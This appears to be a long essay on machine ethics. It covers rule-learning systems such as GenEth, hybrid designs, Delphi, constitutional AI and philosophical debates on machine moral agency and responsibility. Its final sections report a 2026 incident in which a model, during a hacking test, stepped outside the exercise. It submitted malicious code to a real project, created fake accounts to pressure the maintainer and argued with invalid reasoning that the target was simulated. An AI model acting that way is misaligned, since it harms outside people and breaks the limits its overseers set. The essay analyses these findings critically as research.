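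Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. It should let the driver keep control when he or she is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, but take over when the driver hasn't begun to brake for a person in the road. From six such cases, GenEth derived a rule with five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action the better one. One condition is that the action does more to keep the car in its lane, and another is that it does more to prevent imminent harm to people.

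Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would keep the car in the lane. Taking over is better under the lane condition and leaving the driver alone is better under the harm condition, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything, and an ethicist could repair the rule by adding the swerve as a seventh case. But someone has to think of the swerve first, which was also the problem with Briggs's robot and the soda cans.

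To test the system, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

The 88% agreement rate is somewhat generous. One of the judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that judge, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Training cases also made up 60% of the questions. An outside ethicist's agreement on a training case is evidence that the profession shares the verdict the program was given, but not that the program can extend that verdict to a new case. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the agreement. It probably would, but partly because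 the judges would learn which features the system counts.

Refused treatment was the most disputed of the four topics. In 2006 the Andersons started with medicine because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. In 2014 they replied that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that machines shouldn't decide matters on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

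### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Allen and Wallach addressed the whole problem of design rather than one dilemma. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began by asking whether the software of an out-of-control driverless train should take into account that there are five workers on one track and a child on the other. They argued that careful engineers are not enough, because hundreds of people build the parts of a complex system and often none of them can predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. The system itself therefore has to assess its options.

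In a top-down design, programmers encode a moral theory and the machine uses it to rank its options. Allen and colleagues found moral theories poorly suited to this because the theories often yield incompatible recommendations, or none. Some are also impossible to compute, because an action's consequences go on without limit and a program that had to add them all up would never finish.

Bottom-up design lets moral conduct develop through learning or a process like evolution. Children's development is the obvious model, and Allen and his co-authors thought this approach might be the most workable. But upbringing doesn't reliably produce moral people, and they saw little reason to expect better results with machines.

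They also described an engineer's version of the problem, in which ethics is a set of constraints that may be absolute or may, like prima facie duties, give way to stronger ones. Such a machine would have a "bounded morality" and would behave inoffensively as long as it stayed in situations its designers had predicted. This fairly describes Bringsjord's R1 under a good code, and the car under GenEth's rule until the child runs out.

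Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) proposes a hybrid as the remedy. Allen described it in a conversation with Wallach and Anja Kaspersen for the Carnegie Council in about 2022 as a top-down capacity for reflection combined with the learning and fast responses of a trained system. He had argued since 2000 that neither approach works alone. MedEthEx is already a modest hybrid, since people supply the duties and the program learns from cases how to rank them. However, it has no capacity for reflection and can't check whether a verdict it learned from was right.

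Wallach and Allen also proposed placing machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how far a machine acts without supervision, and ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect morally relevant facts and respond to them. A machine low on both has only the safety its designers built in, like Moor's implicit agents, while a machine at the high end of both would have full moral agency. Between these is what they call functional morality, where a machine can assess some of the moral features of its situation and adjust what it does. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no sensitivity. MedEthEx is the other way round, because it weighs duties but a person decides whether to act on its advice.

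Wallach and Allen described the problem in terms they both accepted, but built no system of their own. In the interview, both regret leaving out their main disagreement. Allen thinks people could in principle build fully moral machines, and Wallach doubts it.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought it was a mistake to search for principles. In a 2011 exchange with Allen, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, Dancy pointed out that competent people can recognise negligence case by case without general criteria, and that a slight difference between two situations can change what is right. A machine therefore needs to select the fitting response, whether or not it follows a principle. He suggested that a neural network might learn to do this from cases, as children do under guidance, and that engineers might then copy the complete skill into other machines.

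Allen agreed with much of this. He proposed that moral theories work best as dimensions for judging an action afterwards, and he denied that any general higher-level principle can settle conflicts between rules of thumb. The Andersons were looking for principles that do settle such conflicts. They can answer that Allen's denial concerns general principles, while theirs are local, with one for refused treatment and another for driving. But the swerving driver case suggests that even a local principle needs constant revision.

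### Errors that the judges share

The obvious weakness of learning from agreed cases is that the people who agree may all be wrong. Anderson and colleagues mention the recent shift in medical ethics from paternalism, in which the doctor knew best, to a more active role for the patient. If they had collected their verdicts before that shift, the program would probably have learned to press patients much harder. It would have been just as consistent, and a panel of ethicists from the period would have approved it.

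In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that programs learn from the public instead, by searching the web for what people have considered acceptable and going by the statistics. The Andersons doubted that average conduct was good enough. They cited Eric Dietrich, who had argued in a keynote at the 2006 computing and philosophy meeting in Troy that evolution may have disposed human beings to behave unethically, with ethicists among the exceptions. A better argument for the Andersons' method is that an engineer can trace each clause of a learned rule to the cases behind it, change a verdict that now looks wrong, and run the program again.

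Allen and Wallach would answer that the reflective half of the hybrid could detect a conflict between a learned habit and a stated principle. But people supply the principles too, and may have made the same mistake in both places. Neither design can detect an error that everybody shares. People have no reliable way to detect such errors either, so the objection is strongest against a system that nobody can correct later.

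The other common worry is that the approach won't scale. The Andersons expect each field to have its own duties and principle, which is workable for a pill reminder. A household robot, however, would move between fields all day and have to determine which principle applied. It would also have to score the situation by itself. In MedEthEx, a person answers questions about the patient and the program turns the answers into scores, so most of the work of identifying what matters is done before the program applies its rule.

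### What language models changed

The Allen Institute for AI (which has no connection with Colin Allen) released Delphi in 2021. A user describes a situation in ordinary English and gets back a short verdict, such as that it's okay or that it's wrong. Delphi is a neural language model trained on people's judgments of everyday situations. It descends from the Andersons' idea, and more closely from Rzepka and Araki's, since most of those people were not ethicists.

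In the Carnegie Council interview, Allen was scathing about Delphi. It rated mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but users could get it to rate genocide as acceptable if the act saved enough people. It also produced racist and sexist answers, and within weeks its makers added warnings that it was only an experiment. Allen asked it about putting a system online that gives moral verdicts to ordinary users, and soon got it to answer that this was unacceptable. He also objected on theoretical grounds that the team had rejected top-down design, gone entirely bottom-up and never considered a hybrid.

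The last part of that complaint is out of date. When the team published the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, they described Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States, reported its biases and limited cultural awareness, and tested a hybrid version. Language models are also much better than they were in 2021, so the potato example is poor evidence about current models.

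GenEth could not have been misled by the word "violently", because a person had already turned the situation into scores. Delphi interprets the situation itself, which is a real advance, but unlike the Andersons' systems, it has no readable rule that an ethicist could check or amend.

Wallach remarked in the same interview that nobody before Delphi had seriously tried to build a machine that makes moral judgments. This is unfair to the Andersons, whose learning program he and Allen had listed among such attempts in 2006, but it reflects how far both men had moved from the project. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson had asked them why they concentrated on autonomous machines, when people and machines nearly always work together and people set the terms. Allen came to think that the machines "remain fundamentally dumb" and that people do the adapting, often without noticing. A friend of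 his had started to draw what a Google drawing game could recognise, and was sure that the game was getting better at recognising her sketches, though it wasn't learning anything. Allen's newer work aims to give developers and users the wisdom to know the limits of such systems. His main example of those limits was GPT-3, which lost track of what it had written. "Dumb" is a much less apt word for the models of 2026.

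AI laboratories now combine written principles with learning. Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The company trains the model on the rewritten answers, then on a model's judgments of which of two answers better fits the principles.

This design most resembles Allen and Wallach's hybrid among those from the 2000s, because it combines explicit top-down principles with bottom-up learning. It also resembles Bringsjord's method in that people write the ethical code in advance, but no prover checks the model's actions against it. The principles mainly shape the model during training, and afterwards its conduct depends on billions of learned numbers. When someone asks for a justification of an answer, the model's output can include a principle, but this doesn't establish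 that the principle produced the answer. In GenEth, by contrast, an engineer can identify the clause that determined the result.

Researchers haven't settled how to measure success either. The COIN workshop's *Papers Accepted for Presentation* for 2026 lists "Benchmarking Machine Ethics", by Louise Dennis, Marija Slavkovik and Xin Quan, as a "blue sky" paper, a label that workshops generally give to proposals for future research. The GenEth test already had two problems that also affect benchmarks for language models. Somebody must supply the correct answers, and a consensus of ethicists or of the public may be mistaken. The test questions must also be kept separate from the training material. The Andersons could report that 60% of their questions overlapped with the training material, but any published question may be in a language model's training data, along with arguments about its answer,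 and outsiders usually can't tell.

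## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Bringsjord's hospital robots and the Andersons' pill reminder could work whether or not anyone counts them as moral agents. The question becomes important when such a machine does harm, because the answer affects whom people can blame. Some philosophers think the answer also affects whether anyone should build these machines.

Within IACAP, the fullest discussion took place at "The Machine Question", a 2012 symposium in Birmingham. Its proceedings contain thirteen papers and four posters, whose titles suggest the range of opinion, from Alejandro Rosas's paper "The Holy Will of Ethical Machines" to Ruffo's (2012) poster "The robot, a stranger to ethics". The Andersons gave a keynote talk. Joanna Bryson and David Gunkel, two of the proceedings' editors, disagreed about whether a machine could be a moral subject.

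### Agency without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the most permissive account. On their view, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to describe.

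A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections and reorganises the junk folder overnight has all three properties at the user's level. A programmer who can read the learning algorithm sees the filter follow one fixed set of rules, so at the programmer's level it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that the filter never deletes a message from anyone in the user's address book, deleting one such message makes it evil. Hardly any adult could meet that kind of standard, so the definition works better for flagging harmful software than as an account of moral character. The definition requires no free will, feelings or mental states, and Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less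 morality". They accept that it greatly enlarges the class of moral agents, which includes software and can include animals and organisations.

*Levels of abstraction and morality* objects that Floridi and Sanders's moral agents are essentially just systems viewed at a particular level of abstraction. The spam filter, for example, seems to lose its agency when somebody looks at its source code. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, reports Floridi and Sanders's reply that people don't look like agents at a low enough level either, because an observer sees only the mechanical operations of their bodies.

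Sullins, who first published his paper in 2006, builds on their account but sets stricter conditions. The robot must act without anyone's direct control. Its behaviour must be complex enough that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and must make sense to them only if they suppose that the robot has a responsibility to somebody. In his view, a robot nurse that met these conditions would be a moral agent even if it were not conscious and its beliefs about its duties were "merely apparent".

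The condition about intention excludes very little. As Moor points out, people already explain what a word processor does by saying that it believes they have misspelled a word and wants to correct it. So Sullins's account has to rely mainly on the condition about responsibility to exclude machines, and whether a machine meets that condition can also be judged by appearances.

Moor claims less than Sullins, arguing only that a machine could *do ethics* without the features that make adults full ethical agents. A chess program can play chess without being conscious because it receives the relevant information and processes it well. Free will seems necessary for ethics because people have to overcome temptation and self-interest, but engineers needn't build those into a robot, which could be "more like angels than us". Nobody has an algorithm for ethics, but people manage without one, and a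 robot could use whatever procedure they use. It could make up for a lack of empathy with a theory of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them. In 2007, Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense, and language models have since weakened that objection a great deal.

The chess analogy supports the claim about competence better than it supports Moor's demand that an explicit agent act *from* ethics. A winning move is just as good if the player made it for a silly reason, but many people would think less of a nurse who was kind to a patient only in the hope of an inheritance, even if the patient got excellent care.

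### Life, consciousness and free will

This point about reasons is central to Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby's paper for the Birmingham symposium. They use "moral agent" in the strict sense, which requires responsibility, and reject Wallach's looser usage because, in their view, a moral agent must produce the right results for the right reasons and by the right means.

Their requirements build on one another. A moral agent has to live among other moral agents, have a body suited to the actions in question, and be alive. It needs a concept of morality that it can apply to new cases, and a concept of itself as the one who acted, because taking responsibility requires understanding that "I did this". It must also be able to communicate its moral agency through signs, though not necessarily language.

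Parthemore and Whitby use "alive" in the sense of autopoiesis, an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts and processes that keep it going, and so maintains its own boundary. It needn't be made of cells or have evolved. Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to be alive because they think moral meaning has to be meaning *for the agent*, and they trace all such meaning to a system's preservation of itself. A cash machine, for example, doesn't maintain itself in this way, so it has nothing at stake when it pays out the wrong amount.

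They don't treat the conditions as true by definition, but they expect anyone who claims that a lifeless program is a moral agent to explain why and to show that the claim isn't a metaphor. That burden of proof is reasonable, though life is the hardest of the conditions to defend. A being could presumably understand that it had hurt someone, and care about that, without having to maintain its own body. The ability to care about anything seems to be what matters.

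Torrance (2012), in *The Centrality of Machine Consciousness to Machine Ethics*, is mainly concerned with moral patients. He argues that a being's moral status depends closely on whether it can consciously experience satisfaction or suffering, and that whether a robot can do so is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish. Mark Coeckelbergh had argued instead that people attribute consciousness and moral worth within social relations, so there may be no neutral standpoint from which to correct these attributions.

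Torrance replies by imagining a convention of robots in 2112 at which some delegates claim there is no fact about whether humans are conscious. Most people listening would think those delegates plainly wrong. He adds that a society that wrongly credited robots with feelings could spend resources on them that people need, while one that wrongly denied those feelings could inflict suffering on a vast scale. It is hard to see how Coeckelbergh could call either a mistake.

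This is a strong argument that moral patients must be conscious, but a weaker one that moral agents must be. Torrance argued in other work that consciousness may be just as crucial to agency, and Wallach and Allen wrote with Stan Franklin that machine ethics and machine consciousness are "joined at the hip". A defender of Floridi and Sanders can point to companies, which people blame and fine even though no company has a mind of its own. But every company includes conscious people who make its decisions and feel the consequences, so the example doesn't show that agency can exist without any consciousness.

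Bringsjord wants robots that reliably do right, but he denies that any robot can be a moral agent because he thinks they lack freedom. He illustrated this with PERI, a robot in his laboratory. As Sullins describes the experiment, PERI either holds on to a globe, which stands for doing right, or drops it, which stands for doing wrong, and its program determines which. If the programmers add a random element, PERI can surprise them, but then chance determines the outcome and PERI still hasn't chosen. Sullins answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people too, so the argument would also rule out human moral agents.

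The reply works against the bare claim that programmed actions can't be free. It doesn't show that PERI and a person are alike in the ways that matter, since a person can examine what their upbringing taught them and reject some of it. Sullins also mentions Joseph Emile Nadeau, who held that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it. Nadeau thought that only a strict theorem prover does this, which would make Bringsjord's proof-driven hospital robots freer than human nurses.

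In 2006 Deborah Johnson took a middle position, arguing that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, they are part of the moral world and not neutral, because their designers' intentions are built into them and shape what users do. But they don't act freely, and she held that freedom makes morality possible.

### Who answers for the harm

Some of this disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible, while Parthemore and Whitby define a moral agent as one that can be responsible, so both pairs could describe a spam filter the same way. Moor would hold a faulty ethical robot causally responsible and repair it, without needing to punish it.

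Repairing the machine does not settle which of the people around it are responsible for what it did. Kibble (2012), in *Can an Unmanned Drone Be a Moral Agent?*, asks who would face a court martial if an autonomous drone fired on a wedding party by mistake. He cites British military guidance that holds the last person to give an order responsible and releases the designers from responsibility once the authorities have certified the aircraft. He notes that this assumes the drone will behave predictably afterwards, but that on a battlefield its actions can change its surroundings in ways nobody foresaw.

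This problem is worse when a machine can rewrite itself. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether such a machine could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. There is good reason to think the designer would still be responsible, because they could foresee that the machine might change in unpredictable ways and chose to release it anyway. So calling a machine a "moral agent" in Floridi and Sanders's sense is harmless as long as nobody uses the term to excuse its manufacturer.

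### Whether anyone should build them

Bryson thinks people would use it that way. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson 2012) begins with a generous definition, under which an individual acts morally if it has more than one possible action, its society considers one of them more beneficial, and it can recognise which one and act on that. Dogs and monkeys can qualify. When Bryson once took back part of a visitor's sweater that a capuchin had grabbed, the whole colony barked at her for violating its rule that possession is ownership.

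Machines can already recognise the more acceptable of two actions. Bryson asks whether people should make one that chooses the worse action "of its own volition". She argues that this description would fit a machine only if its makers hid its decision process so thoroughly that nobody could predict its actions and people could train it only with sanctions. Its makers would then be disowning a responsibility that is properly theirs. If someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner may be guilty of manslaughter, and Bryson sees no reason to exempt a robot's owner.

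Bryson makes a parallel argument about moral patients. Engineers can leave suffering and the fear of extinction out of a machine, so that nobody wrongs it by treating it as a tool. She concedes that useful intelligence might need something like pain, though she had seen no proof of this. Even then, she says, society could stop and decide how much agency to permit.

Her description of the machine that nobody should build fits a language model quite well. Its makers can't work out its decisions by inspecting its billions of learned numbers, and they correct its behaviour largely by rewarding some outputs over others. They didn't intend this opacity, which results from the method. So one of her premises, that people have perfect control over how they create a robot, no longer holds for the most capable systems, but her conclusion about who should pay for the damage doesn't depend on that premise.

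Gunkel accepts that the matter is for people to decide, but in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines* (Gunkel 2012) he argues that the usual test for moral patients, whether they can suffer, is unusable. Simroid, a robot for training dentists, cries out when students hurt it, but nobody can directly observe another being's pain, even a friend's or a stray dog's. Daniel Dennett had also argued that people don't have a coherent concept of pain to build into a computer. Gunkel adds that trying to settle the question by building a machine that really felt pain might itself be wrong.

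Gunkel concludes that people decide who counts morally, rather than discover it, and are responsible for that decision. This doesn't establish that any machine has rights, and he doesn't claim it does. His argument is strongest against anyone who is sure that machines can be permanently excluded from moral concern. But uncertainty about pain comes in degrees. The evidence that a dog suffers is far better than the evidence that Simroid does, and a decision that ignored this difference would be bad.

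Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made a more practical objection in 2019, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Machine ethicists usually argue that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, win public trust, resist misuse and reason better than people, and that building them will teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these reasons convincing. A robot can work in a hospital, where a great deal is at stake, without making moral decisions, and much of what people call ethical behaviour in machines is ordinary safety. They argued that the development of commercial artificial moral agents should stop until somebody offered better reasons.

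Adam Poulsen and seven others replied later that year in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. The seven included the Andersons, as well as Rosas and Erica Neely, who had both contributed to the Birmingham symposium. Each addressed the disputed reasons in turn. They disagreed with one another about several, but all believed that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value.

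That belief doesn't answer the demand about products, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept the research and still oppose the sales. A better answer in the Andersons' work is that a machine acting on its own among people will face ethical choices whether or not its makers planned for them. Nao has to do something when a patient refuses a pill. A designer can fix the response in advance, and that may be enough for a pill reminder. Fixing responses in advance works less well for a machine that forms its own plans, as Bringsjord's robot R1 showed. Companies didn't wait for the debate to end, and language models now routinely give moral advice.

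### Tests by conversation and by comparison

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), hoping to avoid the disputes between ethical theories. In the simplest version, judges talk about morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell them apart more reliably than chance.

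Allen and his co-authors saw that this test judges what a machine says, whereas many people care more about what an agent does. So they suggested showing judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with the identifying details removed. The judges might still recognize the machine because it behaved better than the person, so in the comparative version they say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the person. Allen and his co-authors worried that even this standard could be too low, because people expect a machine to avoid some of the wrongs that humans commit.

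Parthemore and Whitby object to any pass-or-fail test of moral agency. They write that nobody has seriously proposed such a test for people, and that using one to decide who can be held responsible would be "grossly unethical", given how much others might conclude from a single failure. They prefer to map how an agent's moral concepts connect, for example whether it treats a lie of omission as a kind of lie, and they describe software for drawing such maps.

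At the same congress, Wallach and Allen gave a paper called *Hard Problems*, whose subtitle places a robot taking the moral Turing test inside the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that convince readers outside, although he understands none of them. If Searle is right, a robot could answer questions about cruelty faultlessly without understanding what cruelty is. The same doubt applies to the machine's justifications, which Moor preferred as evidence, because a good enough rulebook would supply those too.

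Language models made it possible to run versions of the test. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published the results of one in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, with a representative sample of 299 American adults. The participants compared moral evaluations by people with evaluations by GPT-4, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from the computer, the participants did better than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed better than the human ones.

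In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Both experiments measured readers' opinions of writing, and neither included the version of the test that compares conduct.

### When the verdict and the conduct differ

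An incident in July 2026 provided evidence about how a machine behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

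The model had stated that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They returned to the point just before the malicious code went in. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as sixteen pieces of information into that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

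After about four edits, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of bounds. But the edits didn't change what it did, and even with all sixteen, it continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This is a serious problem for any test that relies on conversation, because a judge who put the case to Mythos 5 would have heard the right answer. Of the two kinds of edit, an order stopped the model much more reliably than the information that a real person would be hurt. Parthemore and Whitby would say that an agent that refrains only when told to isn't refraining for a moral reason.

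Moor's method does little better. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often defended the wrong answer with bad arguments. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. A judge who knew less about software might have found some of the arguments persuasive.

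Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, and it was clear in only three models. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's later models tried to deliver such code in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

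All the evidence comes from hacking exercises, where the task is to attack, and the verdicts and the attacks came from separate runs. It therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong while carrying it out. In many of its attacks, Mythos 5 never raised the possibility of harm. The weak-willed robot Bringsjord described, by contrast, knows its duty at the moment it decides to shoot.

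### Language models and the older arguments

Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built from language models have "functional free will". His examples are Voyager, a program that explores the game *Minecraft* and sets its own goals, and an imaginary assassin drone. He thinks observers can't explain the behaviour of either without supposing that it has goals, faces real alternatives and controls what it does. He doesn't claim that either is conscious, or that its intentions interrupt physical causes.

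The argument extends the approach of Moor and Sullins to current systems, and it fits Mythos 5 well, because it is very hard to describe how the model created fake accounts to pressure a stranger without mentioning a goal. The model is also a moral agent on Floridi and Sanders's definition, and an evil one, since some of its actions crossed the threshold. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, the Kansas philosopher who holds that AI can imitate morality without possessing it, could accept every observation in Martela's paper and reply that having goals does not amount to having moral reasons.

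The gap between Mythos 5's verdicts and its conduct gives Sanwoolu's side some support. For Parthemore and Whitby, one sign of moral agency is the ability to derive specific applications from general principles and to act flexibly on them in new situations. Mythos 5 could produce the right application when asked but often failed to use it at work. People do this too, but a man who condemns tax fraud and then commits it is still a moral agent, because he can recognise the inconsistency as his own and others can fairly demand that he answer for it. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can recognise an inconsistency as its own. A fluent apology wouldn't show it, since the model could produce one in the same way that it produced the verdict.
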